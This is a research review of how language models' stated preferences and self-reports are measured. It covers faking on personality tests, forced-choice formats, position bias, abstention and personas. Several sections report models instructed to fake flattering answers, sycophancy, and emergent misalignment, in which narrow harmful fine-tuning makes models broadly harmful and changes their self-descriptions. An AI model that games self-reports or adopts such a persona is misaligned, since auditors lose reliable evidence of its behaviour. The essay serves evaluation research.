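When the models rated statements separately, the instruction to impress moved all five traits in the flattering direction for all nine models. The shifts were comparable to those of people told to fake. Switching to pairs greatly reduced the average shift for every model, and many effects on single traits were close to zero. Okada and colleagues regard an effect of up to 0.2 as negligible, up to 0.5 as possibly acceptable, and anything larger as a reason not to use the scores. Most models exceeded 0.5 with ratings but not with pairs. Some still shifted noticeably with pairs, and larger models were not consistently better.

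A format could also eliminate the shift by producing scores unrelated to personality. For example, a model that answered "about the same" to every pair would show no shift. The researchers therefore correlated the scores from the honest condition with the trait levels they had assigned. This correlation, which they call recovery, was often higher with ratings than with pairs, but with pairs it was still at least 0.50 for most models.

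A correlation of 0.50 is fairly weak for judging individual cases. If the scores are normally distributed, a test with that correlation ranks two randomly chosen personas correctly on a trait about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 0.70, which Okada and colleagues call strong, the figure is about 75%. The comparison somewhat favors the ratings, though, because the models gave 60 ratings but only 30 paired answers.

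### What the pairs cannot detect

Part of the improvement may arise because the questionnaire can't detect some kinds of faking. Suppose the persona who prefers chores to friends fakes by raising both traits by one standard deviation. The utilities go from 1 and −1 to 2 and 0, but their difference is still 2, so the answer doesn't change. This happens whenever the respondent raises both traits equally and the two statements have the same strength *a*.

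All 30 pairs have this property, because each combines two high statements or two low ones, with neuroticism reverse-scored. A model could therefore inflate all five traits together and hardly change its answers. The Thurstonian scores don't have to add up to a constant, but information about a persona's overall level comes mainly from differences in strength between statements and may be slight.

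The recovery figures don't rule this out, because a test can reach "strong" recovery without detecting a uniform shift. A test that perfectly measured how far each trait lies above or below the persona's own average, but contained no information about that average, would miss such a shift. Its scores would still correlate with the assigned traits at about 0.74, given the correlations that Okada and colleagues used to generate the personas.

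Matching itself causes much of this problem. A pair can reveal the overall level only if it sets a high statement against a low one, such as "Respect others" against "Shirk my duties", but then the flattering answer is obvious.

The effect size also depends on how noisy the scores are. A mean shift of 0.4 gives a *d* of 1 if the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.4, but only 0.5 if it is 0.8. Scores based on 30 answers are probably noisier than scores based on 60, so some of the reduction could come from noise.

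### People who fake forced-choice tests

Studies of people also find that forced choice helps, though less consistently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) cites one study in which faking shifted scores by 0.26 with forced choice and 0.96 with ratings, and another in which people faked both formats to a similar degree. Its own analysis found that forced-choice tests resist faking. Conscientiousness scores shifted by 1.27 on tests whose scores always add up to the same total, but by 0.49 on tests whose scores are only partly tied together, so the resistance does not come from the fixed total. Faking was also stronger in experiments than among real job applicants, which suggests that instructions to fake exaggerate the problem.

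### Assigned roles and instructed faking

Okada and colleagues described the known personality in the prompt, so recovering it is like recovering the lizard rule from a model whose system prompt contains that rule. The model has to match "very organised" to a statement about making plans, which it can do without access to anything it learned about itself in training.

Models also follow such descriptions much more closely than people follow their own backgrounds. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), respondents' characteristics explained 41% to 91% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers to ten survey questions, but only 9% to 24% of the variation in people's answers. Questioning is therefore likely to recover a role-played criterion better than a diffuse tendency from training.

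Researchers could test this more directly by fine-tuning a model on cautious choices, then comparing what it reports in ratings and in matched pairs. That would show whether the pairs bring out a learned criterion or only preserve a role the model is playing.

The models were also told to make a good impression, whereas the default assistant may give flattering answers without being asked. If its honest answers are already flattering, an instruction to fake will change them little, and that small shift could be mistaken for honesty. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of two situations is closer to this case because nobody told those models to fake, and it drew some signal from models that denied the behaviour outright.

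The answer format may matter less when the model isn't told to impress. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters and respond to 500 scenarios, once by choosing among three ways of handling emotion and once by rating them. Both formats produced largely the same associations with personality. For instance, more conscientious characters were less inclined to express their feelings genuinely.

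Another weakness is that the desirability ratings came from language models. On a sample of 100 adjectives, the models' ratings had a high correlation with human ones, at 0.95. The models' ratings of the 60 statements have a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the same correlation holds for the statements, human ratings would typically differ by about 0.9 points from the values predicted by the models' ratings, while the models' ratings of two paired statements differ by only 0.03 points on average. People might therefore find some of the pairs quite unequal.

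This matters less for a test of language models than for a test of people, because what counts is which statement the tested model considers more flattering. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the statements agreed almost perfectly, at 0.993. But both models were also among the nine tested, and neither Claude nor the smaller models rated the statements.

Matching also assumes that a statement's desirability stays the same across situations. "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" both scored 8.07 for desirability as descriptions of an adult, but someone applying for an accounting job would do better to choose the first. A model that can identify which statement measures conscientiousness may be able to favour it whenever the situation rewards that trait. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that most of the models it tested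 had traces of well-known questionnaires in their training data. GPT-4o could name both the questionnaire a statement came from and the trait it measured.

### What an auditor gives up

Ratings can be precise and still mislead someone auditing a model, because the model can shift every answer in the same direction, and asking more questions won't remove that bias. Scores from pairs contain more random error, which more pairs would reduce, but adding pairs matched in the same way would do little to recover the overall level.

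Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model gives in to pushback and whether it overstates its certainty, and both faults sound equally bad. Asking the model to choose between them could show which fault is more pronounced without making it admit to a rate for either. The choice would not distinguish a model that does both constantly from one that hardly does either. Ratings could in principle make that distinction, and collecting them under both instructions, as Okada and colleagues did, would show how easily the model can inflate them. But even a small shift may only mean that the honest answers were already flattering, so the auditor still has to measure how often the model actually gives in.

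## What distortions does forcing a choice introduce?

A forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no reason to prefer either option. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. Some questions offered the same portfolio twice, once as A and once as B. An unbiased model would pick each label half the time, but nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means equal treatment of the labels. If A and B stood for two different values between which a model was indifferent, the same bias would lead a researcher to record a strong preference that doesn't exist.

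*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a split between research that treats a model as having stable preferences and research that shows its answers shifting with wording, answer format and option order. Fitting utilities to the model's choices doesn't settle whether its preferences are stable, because the fit treats any remaining inconsistency as random variation.

### A preference for whatever comes first

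Suppose a researcher asks a model whether privacy or security matters more, always listing privacy first, and the model picks privacy 80 times out of 100. Random guessing would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a billion tries, so the model looks decisive. The researcher then lists security first:

| Listed first | Picks privacy | Picks security |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 80% | 20% |
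| Security | 20% | 80% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The model picks the first option 80% of the time, regardless of that option's content. Asking the original question another thousand times would only have measured this position bias more precisely.

A model can also have both a real preference and a position bias. Suppose it picks privacy 90% of the time when privacy comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds of picking privacy are then ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 and ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. Position raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount, so their average, 1.3, estimates the preference, and half their difference, 0.9, estimates the bias. Without the bias, the model would pick privacy about 79% of the time. Buchanan and Foster correct their data this way.

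An overall bias of 80% would be unusual. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three leaned towards the second. But many individual answers can depend on position even when the average is balanced. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that a single fixed order misstated the model's overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, yet the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions when the options were reordered. To detect this, researchers can ask every question in both orders and count how often the chosen option changes. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) did this with questions about social stereotypes in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* and found that swapping changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending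 on the model.

The order of the options matters most when the model has little reason to prefer either one. Buchanan and Foster counted how often seven models picked the same position in both orders, which means position rather than content decided the answer. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the model's estimated utilities were about equal. An answer that changes with the order therefore suggests a weak preference, and a researcher can record it as a tie.

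Estimating the position bias once and subtracting it everywhere is riskier than swapping the order of the options in each question. For Qwen 3 8B, the estimated bias favoured the first option in one set of portfolios and the second option in another. Asking for reasoning before the answer didn't help. With reasoning, the bias of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds, so it would pick the first of two equally good options about 93% of the time instead of 54%.

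### Labels and wording

If the first option is always called A, a model that seems to favour the first position may really favour the letter. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work that identified the labels A to D as a main cause of such biases. Listing B above A in half the questions distinguishes the two, because a model that favours the letter will still favour A when it comes second. Another solution is to replace the letters with random identifiers, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does.

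Buchanan and Foster tried random labels and found no meaningful difference, but labels with their own meaning can strongly affect the answers. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite an experiment in which an open model changed about 70% of its answers when "no" and "yes" replaced 0 and 1, even though the labels' definitions stayed the same.

Changes in wording can also alter a measured preference. Buchanan and Foster phrased their portfolio questions in three ways. Gemma 4 31B's estimated risk aversion hardly changed, but the highest estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was about 60 times the lowest. Researchers can check for this by using several wordings with the same meaning and reporting how far the results differ, since an average alone would hide the differences.

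It can be difficult to tell whether two wordings have the same meaning. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared stated preferences, the values a model's answers express in the abstract, with revealed preferences, the values its choices in concrete cases imply. They wrote 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and paired them with concrete scenarios that varied one factor at a time. The probability that a model followed a given principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

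Some of these differences are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. It chose not to swerve when that would hit two people. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but the general question was only about sacrificing one. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenarios, the model was told that it was "Peter" or "Kate" and asked whom it liked. An opinion about people in general doesn't commit the model to a choice on behalf of either character.

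### Indifference and refusal

A model forced to choose between two options can't answer that they are equal, that the choice depends on the circumstances, or that it would rather not answer. Adding these answers as options is the obvious way to check for indifference. The position of the new options also needs to vary, as the Korean model's abstentions show. The new options may also affect the choice between the original two. When Buchanan and Foster added a clearly inferior third portfolio, the relative odds of choosing each of the first two shifted, substantially for some models.

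Forcing a choice can hide refusals by recording them as preferences. Suppose a model's next word is "A" with 3% probability, "B" with 1%, and something else, such as the start of a refusal, with 96%. A program that compares only the two letters will record a 75% preference for A. Researchers should therefore report how much probability falls outside the options, or how many written replies choose none of them. In the portfolio experiment, Llama 3.1 70B assigned about a quarter of its probability to something other than the two labels.

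A forced answer may still contain some information about a model that would otherwise abstain. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a commercial model that chose "unknown" for 99.5% of questions whose text didn't settle the answer. The small probability it gave to the other options favoured the stereotyped one. They also cite a study of similar models in which removing the option to abstain produced confident stereotyped answers. Such an answer could reflect a real bias, but it greatly overstates how likely the model is to express that bias when it can abstain.

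Discarding refusals creates a different problem because the averages then describe only models that tend to answer. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because it stayed neutral on about 84% of their general questions, even though they had told it to choose. Researchers can guard against this by keeping refusals as a separate category and drawing no conclusion when too many answers are missing.

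### Allowing models to abstain

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how the option to abstain affects the match between stated and revealed preferences in 24 models. It used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which earlier researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

To measure stated preferences, the researchers had a model compare the 16 values two at a time in the abstract, then ranked the values by the share of comparisons each one won. To measure revealed preferences, they gave the model 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must take one of two actions. A language model had labelled each action with the values it supports, so choosing an action counted as a win for its values and a loss for those of the other action. The researchers used these wins and losses to calculate an Elo rating for each value, as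 is done for chess players, and ranked the values by rating.

They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. In the forced version, the model had to pick a value or an action. In the expanded version, it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

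| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Could abstain | Forced | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Could abstain | Could abstain | Near zero or negative for many models |

With 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means a value's two ranks typically differ by about six places, only slightly better than a random order. At 0.7, they typically differ by fewer than four.

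Models often chose the neutral options, which made up between 48.2% and 100% of answers in the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "Depends". In the dilemmas, versions of Mistral 3 8B abstained nearly every time, while the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models usually picked an action.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking in its system prompt, with instructions to follow the higher-ranked value in any conflict. Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B improved modestly, but many models matched their stated rankings less well, and the Claude models consistently got worse. They cite earlier work in which a similar method improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. Using a ranking of 16 values also requires the model to work out which values each action supports, and its judgments may differ from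 the labels used for scoring.

### Does abstaining reveal priorities or select easy cases?

Mahajan and colleagues interpret the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 as evidence that abstaining filters out weak preferences. But they dropped the neutral answers before ranking the values, so the higher score comes from a selected part of the data.

Dropping neutral answers can change a ranking considerably. Suppose a model compares every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings, so that each value appears in 150 questions. Truthfulness wins 6 of its questions and the other 144 answers are neutral, while protection wins 100 and loses 50. If neutral answers are dropped, truthfulness scores 100% and ranks above protection, which scores 67%. If each neutral answer counts as half a win, truthfulness scores 52% and ranks below protection. The researchers excluded neutral answers because they feared many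 ties, but counting neutral answers as half-wins would create few exact ties unless a model was neutral nearly all the time.

A better test would rank the values from the forced answers, using only the pairs on which the same model chose a side when allowed to abstain. If the correlation rose from 0.2 to about 0.7, selecting the pairs would be enough to explain the gain. Removing the same number of pairs at random would show whether the gain depends on which pairs are removed. Mahajan and colleagues report neither comparison. The wording of the questions may also have changed, since their baseline reproduces an earlier protocol that asked about the values in different terms.

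The result would still be useful despite the selection. A model's firm answers may predict its behaviour better than its hesitant ones, which would be worth knowing. But 0.7 would then describe how well the model's firmest stated priorities match its choices, and we could infer little from it about the comparisons on which the model abstained.

The collapse when both sides may abstain is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that was neutral 98% of the time would leave only 60 dilemmas from which to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero could mean that the model has no consistent priorities, or just that too few choices remain to detect them.

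### When the two measurements use different formats

Stated and revealed preferences can also diverge because researchers ask about them differently. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) had seven models rate their agreement with 56 values in 132 scenarios, each combining a country with a topic such as work or religion. The models then chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one going against it, from a dataset of 14,784 actions.

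Models' stated values match their chosen actions poorly or fairly well, depending on the statistic. Shen, Clark and Mitra mainly report F1 scores, which here measure agreement on the cases where a model rejects a value. These scores ranged from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. They are low partly because models endorsed the values in 70–80% of their responses, so rejections were rare. Across all cases, the stated value and the chosen action agreed 81–86% of the time. If ratings and actions were unrelated but both favourable 70–80% of the time, they would still agree in 58–68% of cases, so the actual agreement is better than chance but less impressive than it sounds. Some of the conflicts could arise from comparing averaged ratings with forced choices, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that two-way answers may oversimplify a model's values.

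The formats produced even more different results in a study of trust by Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In 2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms from 1 to 100 for 27 tasks. Every model rated the humans higher, by 5 to 31 points on average. The models then saw ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, and had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better predictor as often as the algorithm was. The models still bet on the algorithm in up to 70% of cases.

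This kind of bias disappeared when both predictors were described as algorithms, so the human and algorithm labels probably did influence the bets. But the bets involved a track record and the ratings didn't, so the conflict between them may not reflect a difference between what the models say and what they do. The result also didn't hold when Bo and colleagues repeated the study in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average trust ratings were nearly neutral, the bets usually went to the better predictor, and the ratings now favoured algorithms slightly more than the bets did.

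Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared formats using the same 5,144 situations. The 35 model configurations rated possible responses, chose between responses in both orders, and wrote their own. Among the 17 configurations with enough usable data, the median configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Ratings and choices were positively associated in all 17, but only 10 passed every check, including whether the association held across all four collections of situations.

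To compare the formats more broadly, the researchers inferred how each model ranked ten basic human values:

| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |

These figures suggest some stability across formats, though free answers match the others least well. *GYROval* (2026) describes the broad order as stable and the finer ranks as shifting, and reports a similar pattern from its own tests. Part of the mismatch could come from the programs that identify values in free text. One found no values in almost half of the answers, while another found several in nearly all of them. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that the data don't yet support a single value profile for any model, because no configuration had enough scorable text to meet their standard in all four collections.

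They also found that when a model's own free answer was one of the options, every configuration with enough data preferred it to the prepared responses. A choice between two prepared responses may therefore leave out what the model would have done, and swapping the options can't fix this. The preference may also arise because models favour text that resembles their own writing.

### Why force a choice at all?

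Most models would probably endorse both honesty and helpfulness if asked about each separately. Only a conflict between them shows which one takes priority. Mahajan and colleagues accept this argument even though they criticise the two-option format. Nottingham, who worked on the same study, has called herself a "binary forced-choice prompt apologist", though she objects to scenarios such as the one about Peter. If a model answers "Depends" to everything, researchers also can't use its answers to predict its behaviour. Such a model may still have preferences, since Claude often stayed neutral on Gu's general questions but took sides in concrete scenarios.

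This argument justifies presenting a conflict, but not removing the option to abstain. The expanded questions in *Mind the Gap* still set one value against another. Defenders of forced choice can reply that a deployed model often has to act. A system that monitors a clinical trial either reports suspicious data or doesn't, and doing nothing has consequences too, so a forced choice is realistic in that case. But if the system could refer the problem to a person, the question should include that as a third action. The researcher can then measure how often the model chooses it and in which conflicts.

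## How do personas and role instructions change what a model says about itself?

A language model can write as many different characters, and "you" in a question refers to whichever one is active. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to choose the riskier of two investments and then asks how it handles risk. A persona can distort the answer by three routes:

- The default assistant persona comes with a stock description, so the model writes that it is helpful, harmless and balanced about risk.
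- A role instruction such as "You are a cautious accountant" makes the model describe an accountant.
- The fine-tuning may have turned the default character into a reckless one, and the model writes what a reckless person would write.

A reckless character's answer would be correct here, but the model could give that answer without any access to what it learned about investments. The same character would probably also claim to drive too fast, which the training did not cover.

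### The assistant's stock description

Google's Gemma introduces itself as a large language model from Google DeepMind that accepts text and images. *Many Are My Names* (2026) presents this reply alongside one the same model gave while playing Lyra Silversong, an archivist in a moss-green velvet robe. Neither reply contains anything a researcher could check against the model's choices.

*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) describes the assistant as a character with a job description but no biography and no settled account of what it is. The job description supplies answers to questions about helpfulness and harm. When a question is about a tendency the job description doesn't cover, the answer has to come from elsewhere, such as text about AI in the model's training data.

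*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After this training, the models described themselves on personality questionnaires as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers on most scales varied less between attempts.

More stable answers were not more informative about behaviour. Across 12 assistant models, only about 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and task behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is an odd standard for accuracy, because a model could describe itself correctly without sharing the human pattern in which, say, extraverts take more risks. The result mainly shows that a trait score from a human questionnaire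 is a poor guide to what a model will do.

A researcher who leaves the system prompt empty is still questioning the assistant persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) measured which tasks Gemma 3 27B prefers with no persona prompt and with "You are a helpful assistant." The two sets of preferences correlated at 0.975.

Changing the model's internal state can remove or restore the assistant character. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) identifies a feature inside Anthropic's older Claude 3 Sonnet that is associated with assistants in dialogue. When this feature was suppressed, the model called itself a person instead of an artificial intelligence. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) instead pushed Llama 3.3 70B towards the assistant, and a hostile character's first-person plans to spread rumours became general remarks about what people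 post online. Self-description therefore depends on the active character, but a model that calls itself a person has not become more truthful. Kutsyk and Zieliński use a more targeted method, training an adapter on unfinished answers such as "Where I can differ from a typical assistant is that".

### When the prompt assigns a role

Han and colleagues also told models to adopt an agreeable persona and tested whether this made them more sycophantic. They asked each model about a moral dilemma, asked again after a user had stated the opposite opinion, and recorded whether the model switched. The persona sharply raised self-reported agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95) but had no statistically detectable effect on sycophancy (0.03). The two coefficients may be on different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

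Someone reading only the questionnaire answers would have concluded that the instruction made the models more compliant. Instructions to make a good impression can mislead in the same way. When the system prompt ranked values, models' choices often did not follow that ranking.

### When fine-tuning changes the character

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful example makes it harmful in unrelated situations. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

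*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that emergently misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful than they did before fine-tuning or after later training reversed the misalignment. The models seem to have access to a tendency they learned. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether self-ratings match behaviour across different kinds of training data.

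The researchers fine-tuned six copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of harmful data. Each copy answered 350 questions ten times, and another model scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). They also showed each copy 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned one, and asked which it more closely resembled. They varied which description came first. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of the ten answers scored above 3, and how often each copy chose the misaligned description. The last column comes from repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B.

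| Training data | Harmful answer in ten tries | Chose "misaligned" (Qwen) | Chose "misaligned" (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

The models' self-reports matched their harmful behaviour in the first three copies but not in the others. Weckauff and colleagues call these two patterns coherent and inverted personas. The inverted personas still rated themselves as more misaligned than the model had before fine-tuning, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned).

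The ten-try figures exaggerate how often a model is harmful. If each answer has the same independent probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

The 65% in the table for insecure code corresponds to a harmful-answer rate (*p*) of just 10%. The researchers asked the models about their "typical behaviour", and a model that answers harmlessly nine times out of ten could reasonably choose the aligned description. However, the same calculation puts *p* at about 30% for the security model and 22% for the legal model, compared with 18% to 23% for the copies that called themselves misaligned. Frequency alone therefore probably doesn't explain why only some models called themselves misaligned. All these averages are higher if some questions provoke harm more reliably than others.

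### Agreement without introspection

Another experiment suggests that even the coherent personas did not base their self-descriptions on their behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues showed each copy one of its own answers beside an opposite answer written by the original Qwen model, and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The copy trained on risky financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. A model that favoured the more harmful option would produce this pattern without recognising its own answers. The insecure-code copy had the opposite preference, choosing its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its own very harmful ones 14% of the time.

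Weckauff and colleagues warn that a model's self-reports may match its behaviour only because both express the same persona. They draw on the Persona Selection Model, a proposal from Anthropic researchers that a model learns many characters from its training text and that later training selects among them. If training on bad financial advice makes a malicious character more likely, the model can call itself malicious because that character would, without consulting its internal states.

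That account doesn't explain the inverted personas, which behaved badly without taking on the matching self-description. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data strengthen the traits behind harmful answers without strengthening those behind self-report. As preliminary support, they found that the internal directions associated with harmful behaviour and with self-assessed misalignment were nearly perpendicular. But this was true of all six copies, so it can't explain why behaviour and self-report agreed in only three. The finding fits better with the warning that such agreement is not introspection.

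A model's self-report can also change with little change in its behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues trained a model on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. Its self-assessed misalignment rose, but its rate of harmful answers barely changed.

The form of the question may also matter. Bozoukov and colleagues found that their insecure-code model usually reported writing insecure code. Their model was trained differently, but the contrast suggests a model could describe a specific habit correctly and still identify with a well-behaved assistant. They also found that models represent different learned behaviours independently, so a single judgement of a model's character is less likely to summarise them.

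An arbitrary criterion, such as the random weights that Plunkett and colleagues planted, is harder to confuse with a persona because a model can't report it just by staying in character. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that the model only retrieves a stored fact about its preferences, but even that fact would describe the planted criterion.

### What a model says, defends and represents

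Whether a persona changes anything beyond the model's words depends on how the model acquired it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied models playing historical characters who would have accepted claims now known to be false. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They created the characters in several ways, including a detailed system prompt and fine-tuning on 300 questions answered in character. For comparison, they produced models with emergent misalignment.

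To see whether a model would defend a claim, the researchers put the claim into its answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also trained a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal state whether a statement is true. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

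| Source of the persona | What the model says | Defends false claims | Rise in truth score of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | In character in 100% of answers about its identity | Less often than after persona fine-tuning | Little change |
| Persona fine-tuning | In character in 98% of answers about its identity | 14% | 0.05 |
| Emergent misalignment | Misaligned in 6% of answers to open questions | 56% | 0.28 |

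After persona fine-tuning on historical characters, the model often withdrew a false claim while continuing to speak as the character. The model with emergent misalignment expressed its new character much less often in open conversation but defended false claims far more. It also reasoned from those claims in 82% of follow-up questions, compared with 34.5% after persona fine-tuning.

The comparison of truth scores somewhat favours emergent misalignment. Its figure of 0.28 covers denials of historical atrocities and praise for their perpetrators, the two subjects on which the scores rose most, while the figure for persona fine-tuning covers everything the character would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model treats it as true. The gap remained when they trained character models and misaligned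 models on the same number of examples, so unequal amounts of training don't explain it.

A more thorough method of character training produced intermediate results. The method first trained the model to prefer a character's answers to its own usual ones, then trained it on self-descriptions written in character. The resulting model defended 62% of the character's false beliefs, slightly more than the misaligned model, but the beliefs' truth scores rose by only 0.12. Two models can therefore defend a claim equally firmly while differing internally.

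These experiments concern beliefs about the world, so they are only indirect evidence about self-description. They suggest that a system prompt can make a model claim a criterion that has little influence on its later answers. Challenging the claim may expose this, but the test is unreliable. The misaligned Llama stood by ordinary true statements only 35% of the time, so a model may withdraw an accurate self-description just as readily as an invented one.

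### Acting paranoid and learning paranoid choices

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, compared a role instruction with fine-tuning for the same trait. They generated 1,000 everyday situations, such as a neighbour looking at the house, with two healthy and two paranoid reactions to each. They trained models to answer with only the number of a paranoid reaction. Other copies learned to choose reactions that were depressed, healthy or negative in a general way, or to choose at random.

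The researchers then gave these models questionnaires designed for people. They scored the responses by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, so a refusal could not affect the result. The table gives the average probability that copies of Qwen 2.5 14B assigned to paranoid and depressive answers.

| Reactions chosen in training | Paranoid answers | Depressive answers |
|---|---|---|
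| Healthy | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Paranoid | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Depressed | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Generally negative | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Training on numbered choices changed a model's answers about itself, and the change was fairly specific to the trait. General negativity explains only part of the paranoia score.

When Milano and Marocco told the original Qwen model to "act paranoid", its performance was superficial and interrupted by advice to seek professional help and reminders that it was an AI. The fine-tuned model added no such disclaimers. When they asked whether people were trying to harm it, it answered that its boss was giving it the silent treatment and that friends were spreading rumours.

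Qwen has no boss, so its answer is false as a report. The model filled in the life of a paranoid person. The answer does correctly reflect a tendency to suspect hostility, so a researcher should check that tendency against the model's choices and ignore the biographical detail.

This comparison rests on example replies, with no counts and no questionnaire scores for the model told to act paranoid. The training task may also have made the fine-tuned model's trait easier to identify. According to Milano and Marocco, the task explicitly instructed the model to select the maladaptive option, and the options contained paranoid language. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about an unstated criterion than training on choices alone would be.

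### Does forced choice escape the persona?

A forced choice prevents the model from adding a disclaimer or inventing a boss, but the persona can still determine which option it picks. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gave a multiple-choice personality test to a model that had learned a made-up word in training. The model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy without the word, but all three scores rose to near the top of the scale when the word was in the system prompt.

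Personas change a model's concrete choices as well as its self-descriptions, so asking for choices instead doesn't solve the problem. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to complete, and estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks from its choices. They repeated this with personas including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. The mathematician favoured proofs and the slacker favoured quick, easy tasks. Kross's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's (−0.15).

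The researchers then looked for a direction in the model's internal state that predicted the assistant's utilities. The direction is a list of weights, and each task's score is the weighted sum of the values in the internal state. For tasks not used in the fitting, the scores correlated with the assistant's utilities at 0.87.

Gilg and colleagues applied the same weights to the internal state of the model playing Kross, and the scores correlated with Kross's own utilities at 0.24. The correlation is weak, but it has the opposite sign from −0.15, so the scores had moved towards the active persona's preferences. If the direction represented only what the assistant likes, it should have predicted Kross's choices badly. Completed harmful tasks scored lower than harmless ones under the assistant persona, but higher under Kross.

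The direction also influenced the model's choices. The researchers added it to the internal state at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. Depending on which task they boosted, the average probability of choosing a given task ranged from about 5% to 95% across the six non-default personas. They could make Kross pick a harmless task over a harmful one, so the direction does more than make the model follow its persona prompt.

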